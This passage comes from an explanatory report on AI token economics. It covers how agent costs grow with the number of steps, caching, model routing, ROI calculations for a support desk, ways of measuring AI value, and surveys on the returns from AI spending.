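Neff borrowed the name from big-O notation, which programmers use to describe how a program's work grows with the size of its task. In *Big-O*, Batchelder explains it with everyday jobs. Counting twice as many beans takes twice as long, so the work is linear. To find a word in an alphabetical encyclopedia, a reader can open the book in the middle, rule out half of it and repeat. Doubling the encyclopedia's length adds only one step, so the work is sublinear. Work that doesn't grow at all is constant, and work that quadruples when the task doubles is quadratic.

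These terms mean little unless an engineer says what is growing. The support desk's token use is linear in the number of tickets, since 200,000 similar tickets need twice as many tokens as 100,000, but it may be quadratic in the number of steps within a ticket. In a blog post, the telecoms software company TelcoDR proposed dividing AI spending into constant, linear, and "quadratic and worse" classes. Its linear class refers to growth in the number of transactions and its quadratic class to growth in the number of steps an agent takes, so a single application could belong to both.

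The savings that companies advertise don't always show that a workload has moved to a different growth class. Neff and Storment both cite Flexpa, a healthcare data company that sent 92% less material to a model after it began using a database to select the relevant records first. If a patient's file doubles in length and the database still returns the same few lines, token use stays constant. If the database always returns 8% of the file, token use still doubles, though from a much lower level.

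Cloudflare's example is closer to a real change of class. Each time an agent calls the model, it normally has to read a description of every tool it might use. For Cloudflare's 2,500 or so functions, those descriptions came to about 1.17 million tokens. The company instead gave the agent two general tools, described in about 1,000 tokens, and let it write code to find and call the functions it needed. Adding another thousand functions should hardly change that number. Storment reports a smaller saving, 81%, when Cloudflare used the same approach for a multi-step calendar task. These are suppliers' own figures for tasks they chose, and other companies may save much less.

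### An agent that rereads its history

Models don't remember earlier calls, so an agent normally sends its whole history again at every step. Suppose each step adds *k* tokens to the history. The agent reads *k* tokens at the first step, 2*k* at the second and *nk* at the last of *n* steps. Adding these gives:

total input = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

If *k* is 2,000, 10 steps need 110,000 input tokens and 20 steps need 420,000, 3.8 times as many. When longer runs double in length, the ratio is closer to four.

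Standing instructions make this growth harder to notice in short runs. If the agent also reads 10,000 tokens of instructions at every step, the totals become 210,000 and 620,000, so doubling the steps only about triples the input. A team that tested its agent on short, easy tickets could therefore underestimate the cost of long ones.

Engineers can reduce the cost by caching the history or by replacing it with a summary. The table uses the invented prices from the first example, $3.00 per million fresh input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. It leaves out standing instructions and any extra charge for storing text. In the last two columns, the agent rereads its history after every ten steps and replaces it with a 2,000-token summary, unless the work is finished.

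| Steps | Full history, no cache | Full history, cached | Summaries, no cache | Summaries, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.33 | $0.09 | $0.33 | $0.09 |
| 20 | $1.26 | $0.23 | $0.78 | $0.19 |
| 40 | $4.92 | $0.71 | $1.69 | $0.40 |
| 80 | $19.44 | $2.38 | $3.52 | $0.82 |
| 160 | $77.28 | $8.59 | $7.16 | $1.66 |

Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the agent still rereads everything, so the cost remains quadratic. After step 21, the company has spent more on cached history than on new text. Summaries limit how long the history can get, which makes the cost roughly linear. They cost more than caching in a run of 80 steps and less in one of 160. (The table covers input only. Writing each summary would add $0.03.)

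A summary can also leave out something the agent needs later, such as an order number, and the agent then has to look it up again or guess. The FinOps Foundation estimates that managing the history in these and similar ways saves 20% to 60% and takes medium to high effort. Caching takes less work and doesn't lose information, so most teams should start there and add summaries if their runs are long.

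One developer's records suggest how much conversation history can add to costs. Ward (2026), in *Tokens*, analysed 7,426 requests made by a coding agent that works on Ward's blog. They used 1.55 billion tokens, an average of about 208,000 per request. At the standard prices for Claude Opus 5, output would have made up only 16% of the cost, and reading and writing the cache the other 84%. Ward had expected output to be the obvious thing to cut. The 84% includes storing new text for the first time as well as rereading old text, and one person's agent is a small sample. Still, output was 43% of the cost in the example of a single support call, so short calls can be a poor guide to the costs of long sessions.

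### What a growth class leaves out

Big-O notation ignores constant factors. *A Brief Introduction to Big-O* points out that two programs have the same complexity even if one always takes 100 times longer than the other. Programmers accept this because they care about what happens when the task becomes very large, but a finance team would care a great deal about a bill 100 times higher.

Many useful ways to save on AI cut costs by a constant factor. Neff says companies can save 40% to 60% of the tokens in a table by listing the field names once instead of repeating them in every row. This doesn't change the workload's class, because a table twice as long still needs about twice as many tokens. The choice of model can matter even more, since a supplier's most capable model can cost 50 to 100 times as much per token as its smallest, according to the FinOps Foundation.

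A workload in a worse class can be cheaper at the sizes a company handles. Over eight steps, the quadratic agent that adds 2,000 tokens a step reads 72,000 tokens, while a linear agent that reads a fixed 50,000 tokens at each step reads 400,000. The quadratic agent becomes more expensive only after 49 steps, so a company whose tickets never take that long should choose the quadratic design.

The number of steps an agent takes also varies from run to run. One ticket may take five steps, and a similar one 35 because the agent followed a wrong lead. When cost grows with the square of the number of steps, a budget based on the average number of steps is too low. If half the tickets take five steps and half take 35, the average is 20, for which the formula gives 420,000 input tokens. The true average is 645,000, or 54% more, because the long runs use so many tokens. A company therefore needs to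 know how run lengths vary, which it can learn from its logs once the agent has been working for a few weeks.

Big-T's three quantities also don't measure the quality of the output. Neff said people at the conference had told him they were using more tokens per line of code because they had added review steps. He worried that companies were under pressure to produce code quickly instead of getting it right at the start, but an agent that reviews its work may also save money later, and a token count can't show which is happening.

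### Adding quality to the measure

Two academic papers connect token use with quality. *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation* (Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) studies prompting strategies, which are ways of asking a model to do a task. A simple strategy is to ask once, while a more elaborate one is to ask for several worked answers and take the most common result.

Their paper proposes Big-O<sub>tok</sub>, a notation for how a strategy's token use grows, and Token Cost, a measure of the tokens it uses relative to its performance. They applied both to several common strategies and found sharply diminishing gains from using more tokens.

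In a hypothetical example, asking a model once takes 500 tokens and gets 70% of questions right, or about seven tokens per percentage point. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer takes 5,000 tokens and gets 76% right, or about 66 tokens per point. Each of the six extra points takes 750 more tokens. That may still be good value if a mistake is expensive, so a company also needs to know what each extra point is worth.

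Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, starts from the required quality instead. Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, defines token complexity as the minimum expected token cost of reaching a specified level of output quality when a task goes to a group of AI models. In symbols, for a required quality *q*:

token complexity(*q*) = lowest expected token cost of any method with quality of at least *q*

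"Expected" means averaged over possible runs, so long and unlucky runs count. The minimum covers every possible method, including ones nobody has tried. A company that has tested three methods therefore knows only that its task's token complexity is no higher than the lowest average token count among those that were good enough.

Sypherd and colleagues' notation is the closest to Big-T because it describes growth, but it applies to a prompting method rather than a whole application. Wang's definition is more useful for choosing a model because a company must first decide how good the output has to be, then compare prices only among methods that meet that standard.

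### From growth class to model

Neff's talk suggests that engineers should first look for anything that ordinary code or a stored answer can handle, then classify what is left and route it to a suitable type of model, and finally tidy up the prompts and data formats. He expects the largest absolute savings to come from work done before any model runs.

Short tasks, such as sorting an email, end before the history builds up. The company can choose the cheapest model that handles each request well. List prices are a reasonable guide here, provided the models write answers of similar length.

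For long tasks, the number of steps can matter more than the price per token. Suppose a cheap model takes 20 steps and a model at twice the price takes 10. Without caching, the input costs $1.26 on the cheap model and $0.66 on the expensive one. With caching, it costs about $0.23 and $0.17. The expensive model's input would still cost less at up to 3.8 times the cheap model's price per token without caching, or 2.7 times with it.

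The investor Tunguz gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It cost 67% more per token than the company's Sonnet model but used 76% fewer tokens to reach the same outcome, so a task that cost $1 on Sonnet would cost about $0.40 on Opus. These are a supplier's figures, and the calculation assumes that every kind of token fell by the same proportion.

Switching models partway through a long task also costs money, because a cache normally works only with the model that created it. Suppose an agent has built up 40,000 tokens of history over 20 steps, and the router moves it to a model at a third of the price. The company has to pay the new model's full rate for the entire history, so the next step's input costs $0.042 instead of $0.018. The company recovers the difference two steps later. Switching once can be worthwhile, but a router that switches repeatedly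 could waste much of the saving.

For unbounded tasks, a company should set a limit before it compares models, because an agent that never stops will eventually exceed any budget, whatever the price per token. The FinOps Foundation recommends reviewing the design of autonomous agents before deployment, with limits on their depth and retries. If the example agent has to stop after 40 steps, its input can't cost more than $4.92, even if the cache fails.

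A workload's growth class should also last longer than the choice of model. Neff once offered some developers free, unlimited use of any model they chose, if he could decide how long they had to keep it. They turned him down, and he thinks committing to any model for more than six months would be foolish. An agent that resends its history will still do so on next year's model, although a better model may need fewer steps.

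### Routing and the cost of mistakes

Two older projects introduced the main ways of routing requests between models. FrugalGPT tries a small model first, scores the answer, and moves to a larger model if the score is too low. RouteLLM decides where to send a request using data on which answers people preferred.

In the FrugalGPT design, the company pays for both models whenever the small model's answer scores too low. If the small model costs a tenth as much per request as the large one, the design saves money on tokens as long as fewer than 90% of requests go on to the large model. That is easier to achieve than recognising bad answers, and a wrong answer that gets a high score goes straight to the customer.

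In the Tokenomics Foundation's September survey, 86% of respondents were using or evaluating a router. Those using one were more likely to say they could show value to their finance chief, though the router may not be the reason.

The published savings are large but often come without a measure of quality. The FinOps Foundation says routing can cut the average cost of a query by 60% to 80% "while preserving quality where it matters", but gives no test results. Storment reports savings of 30% to 65% for systems that normally give the model a few relevant passages and send it much longer documents only when the search seems unreliable. He says answers to the hard questions stay as good, but gives no scores. Uber's 34% fall in cost per 1,000 requests is calculated with the model held constant, so it isn't evidence for routing.

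The support desk shows why cost and quality belong in the same calculation. Suppose 60,000 of its 100,000 monthly tickets are simple and 40,000 are hard. The current model uses $0.276 of tokens per ticket and solves 80% of the simple tickets and 55% of the hard ones. A small model costs a tenth as much and solves 78% of the simple tickets and 20% of the hard ones. A person handles each unsolved ticket, which costs $5. The router sends all the simple tickets to the small model, but may send some of the hard ones there by mistake.

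| Method | Token bill | Tickets solved | Cost of unsolved tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model for everything | $27,600 | 70,000 | $150,000 | $177,600 |
| Small model for everything | $2,760 | 54,800 | $226,000 | $228,760 |
| Router, no mistakes | $12,696 | 68,800 | $156,000 | $168,696 |
| Router, 10% of hard tickets misrouted | $11,702 | 67,400 | $163,000 | $174,702 |
| Router, 20% of hard tickets misrouted | $10,709 | 66,000 | $170,000 | $180,709 |

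A perfect router cuts the token bill by 54% and saves the company $8,904 a month overall. As the router makes more mistakes, the token bill keeps falling while the company's total cost rises. With 20% of hard tickets misrouted, engineers could report a 61% cut in token spending while the company lost $3,109 a month.

The answer also depends on the quality the company requires. The cheapest method in the table that solves at least 68% of tickets is the perfect router, at $12,696 in tokens. Only the current model solves at least 70%, and its tokens cost $27,600.

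Test scores may not be enough to choose the small model safely. Neff noted that many models now have similar top scores on standard benchmarks, and suggested that cheaper models are catching up partly because the tests aren't getting harder. He took this as a reason to try open-weight models. It is also a reason to test them on the company's own tickets, since two models with the same score on an easy test can perform differently on hard work.

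The desk could check a router already in use by sending a random sample of the tickets meant for the small model to the current model instead. If 10% of hard tickets were misrouted, the current model would solve about 78% of this group and the small model 74%. A sample of 2,000 tickets would usually be enough to detect that gap and would add about $500 to the token bill.

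## Measuring what AI spending returns

Routing and caching can lower the support desk's costs, but the company also has to put a value on the agent's work before it can calculate a return. In August the Linux Foundation announced that the Tokenomics Foundation's value framework would begin with the share of work that AI completes without human involvement, and would compare it with what the process costs today.

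The announcement contains no formula, but the simplest one that fits the description is:

net gain = tasks × share completed × present cost per task − full AI cost

### The support desk's return

Suppose the company's staff used to handle all 100,000 monthly tickets for $6 each, and the agent now completes 40% of them without help. (These assumptions differ from those in earlier examples, where the agent solved 70% of tickets and a person handled each of the rest for $5.) The company avoids $240,000 of staff work a month. After the full AI cost of $110,400, the monthly gain is $129,600, a return of 117%.

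The agent breaks even if it completes 18,400 tickets, or 18.4% of the total. The break-even figure is useful to a manager who doubts the claimed 40%, because the agent could do much worse than that and still pay for itself.

But the calculation leaves out some of the agent's costs. Some customers write back because the agent's answer didn't solve their problem. When the agent doesn't complete a ticket, an employee has to read what it tried before starting work, and may have to calm the customer down. The table adds 4,000 repeat contacts and $0.50 of extra handling for each of the 60,000 tickets the agent didn't complete.

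| Item | Simple version | With side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work avoided | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Repeat contacts, at $6 each | – | −$24,000 |
| Extra handling, at $0.50 a ticket | – | −$30,000 |
| Full AI cost | −$110,400 | −$110,400 |
| Net gain | $129,600 | $75,600 |
| Return on the AI cost | 117% | 68% |

The side effects also raise the break-even share from 18.4% to about 27% if a tenth of completed tickets always lead to a repeat contact.

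Even the 68% depends on an accounting choice. The table subtracts the extra $54,000 of staff work from the savings. A company could instead add it to the cost of the AI, bringing that cost to $164,400. The gain would still be $75,600, but the return would be 46%. Two companies with identical desks could therefore report different returns, so a standard would have to specify one method.

It would also have to define "without human involvement". The desk's staff check one ticket in 20, including about 2,000 of the 40,000 that the agent completes. If a check counts as involvement, the share falls from 40% to 38%, and the company could raise it again by checking fewer tickets. A better rule would not count routine checks as involvement but would include their cost, as the $110,400 already does.

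### Freed time and cash

The $240,000 is the value of staff time, which the company still pays for. To benefit from the time saved, it could employ fewer people, avoid hiring as it grows, or give the staff other useful work. If it does none of these, it saves no cash and spends $110,400 a month more than before.

After accounting for side effects, the agent frees $186,000 of staff time a month, for a calculated return of 68%. To cover the cost of the AI, the company must turn at least 59% of that time into lower pay costs or useful work. If it manages only half, it loses $17,400 a month.

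Cuts in staff seem to be rare so far, at least in finance departments. In a survey by SpendHound (2026), which sells tools for managing software spending, only 6% of respondents said AI had reduced headcount in finance. SpendHound says teams are moving people to higher-value work instead. That may be a better use of the time than cutting jobs, but a company that wants to count it should be able to name the work and say roughly what it is worth. (The 6% also leaves out hires that a company would have made without AI, which save cash without reducing headcount.)

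A finance team could handle this by reporting the staff time freed and the cash saved as two separate figures. The Linux Foundation says the planned AI Value Frameworks will cover labour planning, and a rule on reporting both figures would probably belong there.

### Choosing the baseline

The foundation has proposed using the current cost of the process as a baseline. Its roadmap does not include a control group, a staged rollout or a quality audit, so companies that want those have to design their own.

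Even today's cost of $6 per ticket can mislead, because it is an average and the agent will mostly complete the easy tickets. Suppose the 40,000 easiest tickets cost $4 each and the rest about $7.33, which still averages $6. The agent then avoids only $160,000 of staff work. Before any side effects, the gain is $49,600 and the return is 45%, down from the original 117%. A manager might also see that the staff's average cost per ticket has risen to $7.33 and wrongly conclude that the staff have slowed down.

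The company can avoid both mistakes by recording the cost of each type of ticket before it switches on the agent, because it cannot measure the old process's costs once that process is gone.

The word "today" also becomes a problem after the first year, because by then the agent is part of the process. A company should date its baseline and keep using that baseline, adjusting it for changes in wages. It also has to watch the number of tasks. If instant answers encourage customers to send 10,000 questions they would once have looked up themselves, and the agent completes them all, the formula adds $60,000 of avoided staff work that no employee would have done.

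When a company is deciding whether to buy an AI agent, the best alternative is a better baseline than today's cost. Suppose a clearer help page would cost $5,000 a month and prevent 10,000 tickets, for a net gain of $55,000 a month without any AI. The agent's gain of $129,600 is still larger, but only by $74,600.

### Checking the quality of completed work

A company can close a ticket without solving the customer's problem. Repeat contacts reveal some of these failures, but not those where the customer gives up or goes to a competitor.

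An audit sample would catch more of them. The desk's reviewers already look at about 2,000 of the agent's completed tickets each month. If they choose those tickets at random and find that 8% failed, the true rate is probably between about 7% and 9%. That would mean around 3,200 of the month's 40,000 completed tickets were not really complete. Ideally, the reviewers should not know whether a person or the agent wrote the reply, and they should apply the same test to both.

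The comparison with staff matters because people make mistakes too. In the example, 10% of the agent's completed tickets led to a repeat contact. If the rate were 6% when staff handled the same kind of tickets, only 1,600 of the 4,000 repeat contacts would be due to the agent, and the gain would be $90,000 instead of $75,600. A quality check can therefore raise or lower the calculated return.

Fuller acknowledged to TFiR that some ways of saving money on AI affect the quality of the work, which was rarely an issue when companies fitted hardware to a known workload. He expects good practice to come from experiments and better tools, but companies can already audit a sample of the work without either.

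### Separating AI from everything else

If the company simply compares costs before and after it introduced the agent, it credits the agent with the effects of everything else that changed. With the side effects included, the desk's total cost falls from $6.00 a ticket to $5.24. But suppose the company also fixed a confusing order form that month, and tickets would have cost $5.70 without the agent. The agent's contribution is then about $0.46 a ticket, or $45,600 a month, and the return is 41%.

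The company can find that $5.70 with a control group. It could send a randomly chosen 10% of customers to the staff as before and compare the cost per ticket in the two groups. Choosing customers rather than tickets keeps any repeat contact in the same group as the first. The comparison then includes repeat contacts and extra handling, so no one has to estimate them.

Keeping the agent off 10,000 tickets would cost the desk about $13,700 a month in lost savings if the original estimates are right. That is reasonable for a month or two, given that the company spends $110,400 a month on the agent. The comparison may still understate the agent's benefit, because the agent leaves staff with fewer tickets, which lets them answer the control group's questions faster too.

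Random assignment is harder with a tool that a whole team uses, such as a coding assistant, so companies usually stage the rollout instead. For example, some teams get the tool in January and others in April, and the company compares the two groups in between. The company should choose the order at random, because teams that volunteer to go first are probably more enthusiastic and might have improved without the tool.

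Fuller recommends that companies start with one area of AI use and expand from there. His advice was about controlling spending, and following it doesn't give a company a comparable group without AI to measure returns against.

### Work that AI assists

The completion share leaves out the value of AI help on tasks that a person finishes. Suppose the agent drafts replies for the 60,000 tickets it can't complete, and the drafts save staff a quarter of their time on those tickets. That would be worth $1.50 a ticket, or $90,000 a month, but the formula would count none of it because a person worked on every one of those tickets.

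This is a serious gap, since much of what companies buy is assistance. Fuller separates AI that employees use to be more productive from AI in products that customers use, and says each must be measured differently. The completion share works well for support desks and document processing, where tasks are similar and easy to count, but much less well for programmers, lawyers and managers.

For assisted work, a company could switch the tool on for randomly chosen tasks or employees, then compare the total time per finished task, including time spent checking what the AI wrote. It would also need to audit the results. The announcement doesn't describe such a test, although the planned work on labour may cover it.

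Some companies ask their employees instead. In LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026), Emily Nakashima, who runs engineering at the software company Honeycomb, describes asking everyone to try to double their impact with AI within a year. The engineers first asked how the company would measure this. Nakashima played down formal measurement and relied mainly on the engineers' own reports, which she finds match their work fairly well.

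Asking employees how AI has affected their work is cheap and can reveal benefits that nobody thought to count. But Nakashima says it requires a lot of trust, and employees who fear for their jobs have reasons to overstate or understate the effect. She would like managers to report on their teams too. Even then, a finance chief can't put "I have twice the impact" into an ROI calculation.

### New revenue

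AI can also help a company sell more, but the starting formula leaves this out because it counts only avoided costs. In his May essay, Storment listed revenue growth and customer lifetime value among the business measures companies should use alongside token metrics. The Linux Foundation also says the AI Value Frameworks will cover business models and the cost of goods sold, so they are at least intended to address revenue.

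Companies can easily overstate AI's part in a sale. Suppose an online shop adds an AI adviser that recommends products, and shows it to 500,000 of 1 million visitors, chosen at random. Of those who see it, 3.2% place an order, compared with 3.0% of the others. The average order is worth $80, and the shop keeps 40% of that after paying for the goods.

| Way of counting | Orders credited to AI | Value |
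|---|---|---|
| All sales to visitors who saw the adviser | 16,000 | $1,280,000 |
| Extra sales compared with the control group | 1,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit on the extra sales, before the cost of AI | 1,000 | $32,000 |

The last row is the one to compare with the adviser's cost. A vendor that showed the shop only the first row would report sales accurately but overstate the benefit 40-fold.

The control group has to be large to detect such a small effect. With 50,000 visitors in each half instead of 500,000, a difference of 0.2 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. Many companies can't run this test because they sell a small number of expensive things. A firm that wins 12 large contracts a year will have to rely on judgement, and it should label the result as an estimate.

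### Failed experiments

A company that reports the return on only its successful projects leaves out part of the cost of finding them. Suppose the support desk gains $75,600 a month for a year, and in the same year the company tries four other agents and shuts each one down after spending $40,000 on it. The desk's return is still 68%, but the return on the whole programme is 50%.

The company needs the first figure to decide whether to keep the support agent, and the second to judge whether its AI spending as a whole is paying off. Problems start when someone presents the first as if it were the second, which is tempting because presentations tend to leave out failed pilots.

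The remedy is to start a list of AI projects before anyone knows the results. Each project gets a budget, a measure of success and a date for deciding whether to stop. The company then counts every listed project in the total, even those that never reached a customer.

Fuller told TFiR that some token spending won't produce a return, and that companies have to accept this because they learn what works by experimenting. He is right, but companies can use this argument to excuse almost any amount of waste if nobody adds up the failures. He didn't suggest a rule for including failures in a company's return.

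### How targets distort the numbers

Like Uber, Meta had an internal leaderboard. According to LeadDev, it ranked engineers by the number of tokens they used, and Meta took it down after the public learned of it. Token counts appeal to managers because suppliers record them automatically for thousands of engineers at once, and because a company under pressure to show that its AI tools are paying off can point to a rising number.

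An engineer can use more tokens without producing anything. Ankit Jain, who founded a community for senior engineers, points out that people could use their tokens to run a personal AI agent. He compares token rankings to the old habit of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote.

Token counts can be a decent measure of whether employees have adopted AI tools, but can become a harmful target within months. Angie Jones, a former vice president at the payments company Block, tracked them while the company was introducing AI tools because she needed to know whether people had started using the tools. Once people clearly had, she stopped tracking token counts because they didn't measure productivity.

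Leaderboards seem to have become less common since. IDC's *Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn’t* (2026) discusses a Washington Post report that the practice was fading, and cites Airbnb, whose technology chief described tracking throughput and quality instead.

A completion share is a much better measure than a token count, but it would cause trouble as a target. Suppose the support desk's manager gets a bonus for raising the share from 40% to 50%. The manager can do this most easily by making it harder for customers to reach a person and by closing any ticket if the customer doesn't reply within a day. The agent is then credited with completing another 10,000 tickets, and the formula shows an extra $60,000 a month.

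However, if 7,000 of those customers write back, about $42,000 of the work must be done after all. If another 400 customers, each worth $100 in profit, stop buying from the company, it loses $40,000 more. The company is then roughly $20,000 worse off in a month when the manager earns a bonus. The lost customers won't appear in the support desk's accounts, so nobody may connect their loss to it.

Jain's solution is to use several measures together, so that gaming one makes another look worse. He takes the idea from DORA metrics, five measures of how well teams deliver software. For the support desk, the completion share could sit beside the rate of repeat contacts and the failure rate in the audit. Closing tickets early would raise the completion share, but it would also raise the other two rates. It would also help if the auditors didn't report to the manager who gets the bonus.

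### Other published measures

Several companies and writers have proposed measures of AI value. They mostly agree that counting tokens is not enough, but differ on what to count instead. *Dollars And Sense At FinOps X 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, says the value of AI has to justify its cost and treats token economics as only one part of that comparison.

Salesforce counts "agentic work units", which convert inputs such as tokens and computing into an amount of completed work. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reports that Singapore Airlines uses them to track how long agents take to resolve customer service issues, and the retailer Williams Sonoma uses them to assess how agents work through product recommendations. The formula for the units is complex, and its output is unique to each customer.

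That may make the unit useful inside one company, but it rules out comparisons between companies, which are one of the Tokenomics Foundation's main aims. It also makes Salesforce's total of 2.4 billion work units hard to interpret, since a unit at an airline and a unit at a furniture shop don't represent the same amount of work. Because Salesforce sells the agents as well as the measure, a buyer would want to check the result against its own records.

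Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Token-to-Work Efficiency Only Works When You Decide What Counts as Work*, are stricter about quality. They count a task only if it passes checks for quality, accuracy and business acceptance, and they include the tokens used in retries and failed attempts:

Token-to-Work Efficiency = valid units of work ÷ millions of tokens used

The support desk uses 16,800 million tokens a month. If 36,000 of the agent's 40,000 completed tickets pass the checks, its score is about 2.1 valid tickets per million tokens. The measure's weakness is that it counts all tokens equally, regardless of price, so the score wouldn't change if the desk's cache failed and added $32,400 to the token bill. Rike and Buchanan recommend using the measure with others, and cost per solved ticket would be the obvious choice.

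Oracle, a founding member of the Tokenomics Foundation, recommends a separate measure for each use of AI. In customer service, Oracle's *AI Token Economics* suggests first-contact resolution, the share of customers whose problem is solved the first time they get in touch. First-contact resolution suits the support desk better than the completion share because it falls when a ticket is closed badly. But a company with ten uses of AI then has ten measures, which it can't add up until it converts each into money.

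*What is agent tokenomics?*, from the network equipment maker Cisco, sorts tokens into those that moved a task forward, those that improved reliability, and those that achieved nothing because the agent was repeating itself or making things up. Of the $1,380 the support desk spent in a day, the $255 for checking replies would count as reliability. Engineers could use this to find waste, although deciding which tokens achieved nothing is often a matter of opinion, since an agent that searches the wrong database still learns that the order isn't there.

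LeadDev describes a four-level scale for how software engineers use AI, developed by an engineer at a large technology company. It runs from asking an AI tool quick questions to writing detailed specifications and directing several agents. The engineer noticed that people at higher levels file fewer bug reports, because they fix problems as they find them. The scale measures how much work people hand over to AI, which might help a company plan training, but not whether the work was worth doing. Fewer bug reports could also mean that people have stopped looking for bugs.

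The table shows how some of these measures would respond to three changes at the support desk, all of which leave the company worse off.

| Measure | The cache fails | The agent closes 10,000 more tickets badly | Half of the freed staff time goes unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | No change | Little change | No change |
| Share completed | No change | Rises to 50% | No change |
| Token-to-Work Efficiency | No change | Little change | No change |
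| First-contact resolution | No change | Falls | No change |
| Net gain, by the foundation's approach | Falls by $32,400 | Rises by $60,000 | No change |

The foundation's approach is the only one here that reflects the failed cache, because it is the only one that includes the full cost in money. It gets the badly closed tickets wrong, but borrowing Rike and Buchanan's acceptance checks would solve most of that problem:

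net gain = tasks × share completed and accepted × present cost per task − full AI cost

None of the five units measures the unused staff time, which the company has to track through its payroll and hiring plans. They also can't show what would have happened without AI, so the company still needs a control group or a staged rollout.

### The foundation's work on value since August

When the foundation launched, it had not decided which value metrics to use. Storment asked in his interview with IT Brew whether the right one was a shorter time to revenue or higher productivity, and said the answer would vary by company. He advised each company to form a small team of engineering, finance, technology and business leaders to agree on what the company will report.

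That is sensible advice, but it conflicts somewhat with his plan for metrics that let companies compare themselves with their peers. If every company chooses its own measure, they can't compare results. The foundation could solve this by setting standard measures for common types of work. Two support desks could compare their completion shares if they used the same definition of a completed ticket and the same audit, even if neither could compare itself with a team of programmers.

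In the Tokenomics Foundation's September survey, respondents who were very confident that they could connect AI spending to a business outcome tended to track concrete outputs, such as tickets, revenue and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). They also tended to meter their spending and assign it to teams and workloads. This is only a hint about which measures work in practice, because the group was just 9% of the 472 respondents, or about 40 people, and their confidence doesn't prove that their numbers were right. Pull request counts are also easy to inflate by splitting one change into several.

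Advertising for Storment's recorded webinar with Apptio still calls defining the value of token use "challenging" and describes the value gap as a crucial missing piece of the cost puzzle.

The FinOps Foundation's *AI FinOps* describes working out how AI is changing the business model and workforce as a shared duty of senior executives. Executives have to decide what happens to freed staff time, since a FinOps analyst can't. But to measure returns, somebody also has to record the baseline, draw the audit sample and keep the list of failed projects, and these tasks may not get done if all the executives share responsibility for them.

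## What surveys and field studies show about returns on AI spending

In the Tokenomics Foundation's September survey, 39% of respondents were not confident that they could connect their company's AI spending to a business outcome its finance chief would accept, and another 34% were only slightly confident. Other surveys suggest that large financial gains from AI are rare, although their definitions of a gain differ. Researchers who measured programmers' work directly found large increases in the amount of code and much smaller increases in finished software.

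### The State of Tokenomics survey

The foundation collected 472 responses from 11 industries. Of the respondents, 43% named proving value or ROI as one of their biggest challenges, 27% named seeing and assigning their spending, and only 7% named the complexity of costs or pricing. When asked what they wanted from AI suppliers, 23% said more transparent and detailed data and 4% said lower prices.

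These answers suit the foundation, which writes standards for billing data and value, so it matters who gave them. The foundation reported the respondents' industries and revenues but not how it recruited them. They are probably not typical, since about 40% work for technology companies and 88% said their company had decided who is responsible for the economics of AI. Many may have come from the foundation's own community, and people who track costs for a living are more likely than most to want better data.

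The 7% also understates how many respondents worry about cost. Respondents also named forecasting and unpredictable costs (11%) and efficiency (9%). They could give more than one answer, so up to 27% may have mentioned cost in some form.

The foundation's revenue figures are inconsistent. It gives the companies' total revenue as $4.6 trillion and their mean revenue as about $21 billion, but 472 companies with that mean would have a total of nearly $10 trillion. Its totals for each industry add up to about $8.5 trillion. Several people from the same large company may have responded, and the foundation may have counted that company once in one total and several times in another. If so, the survey covers fewer companies than it has responses.

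The foundation also says that confidence falls as revenue rises, which its own figures contradict:

| Company's annual revenue | Share of respondents who were confident |
|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 34% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 14% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 17% |
| Over $10 billion | 23% |

Confidence is highest at the smallest companies, drops sharply in the next size group and then rises. The foundation's chart orders the groups by confidence instead of size, which makes confidence appear to decline steadily. If the four groups had similar numbers of respondents, the gap between the smallest companies and the two middle groups would be too large to attribute to chance, but the rise from 14% to 23% could be due to chance. It is plausible that small companies do better, because a company with one product and two suppliers can fairly easily see what AI does for it.

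Some of the confidence looks misplaced. About 66 respondents were very confident that they could see their AI spending, and the foundation says a quarter of them, or about 17, could show an outcome. About 40 respondents were very confident that they could connect spending to an outcome, so more than half of those 40 must have been less confident that they could see their spending than that they could connect it to an outcome.

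The foundation reports that companies with a router, which picks a model for each request, were four times as likely to be able to show value to their finance chief. Good management may explain the whole difference, because well-run companies are more likely both to install a router and to measure their results. In the invented sample below, 40% of well-run companies and 5% of the others can show value, whether or not they have a router.

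| Companies | With a router | Of these, can show value | Without a router | Of these, can show value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 90 | 36 | 10 | 4 |
| Others | 60 | 3 | 240 | 12 |
| All | 150 | 39 (26%) | 250 | 16 (6.4%) |

Router users in this sample are four times as likely to show value even though the router makes no difference to anyone. The foundation could test its claim by comparing companies that meter their spending equally well, or by surveying the same companies before and after they install a router.

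### What other surveys count as a return

In May, Storment cited McKinsey's 2025 survey of AI use in business, in which 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function but only 6% qualified as high performers. He described the high performers as attributing more than 5% of EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, and said token economics is meant to close the gap between use and measured impact.

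*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the new edition, reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Of these, 89% said their organisations use AI, but the share of high performers was still about 6%. Some 37% credited AI with any positive effect on EBIT, about the same as in 2025, although the share using AI at scale had risen from 38% to 44%.

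McKinsey counts respondents as high performers only if they credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's earnings and also say that it has seen "significant" value from AI. Storment's summary and McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers*, a short article on the 2025 results, both leave out the second condition. The share of companies that meet the first condition may therefore be higher than 6%.

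A company's gain from AI as a share of its earnings also differs from its return on AI spending. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year. The first spends $1 million on AI and gains $3 million, a return of 200%, but the net gain is only 2% of its earnings. The second spends $50 million and gains $56 million, a return of 12%, but the net gain is 6% of its earnings. The second company could qualify as a high performer, and the first could not. McKinsey's 6% share of high performers shows how rarely AI transforms a company's finances, but it is little help in estimating how often AI pays for itself.

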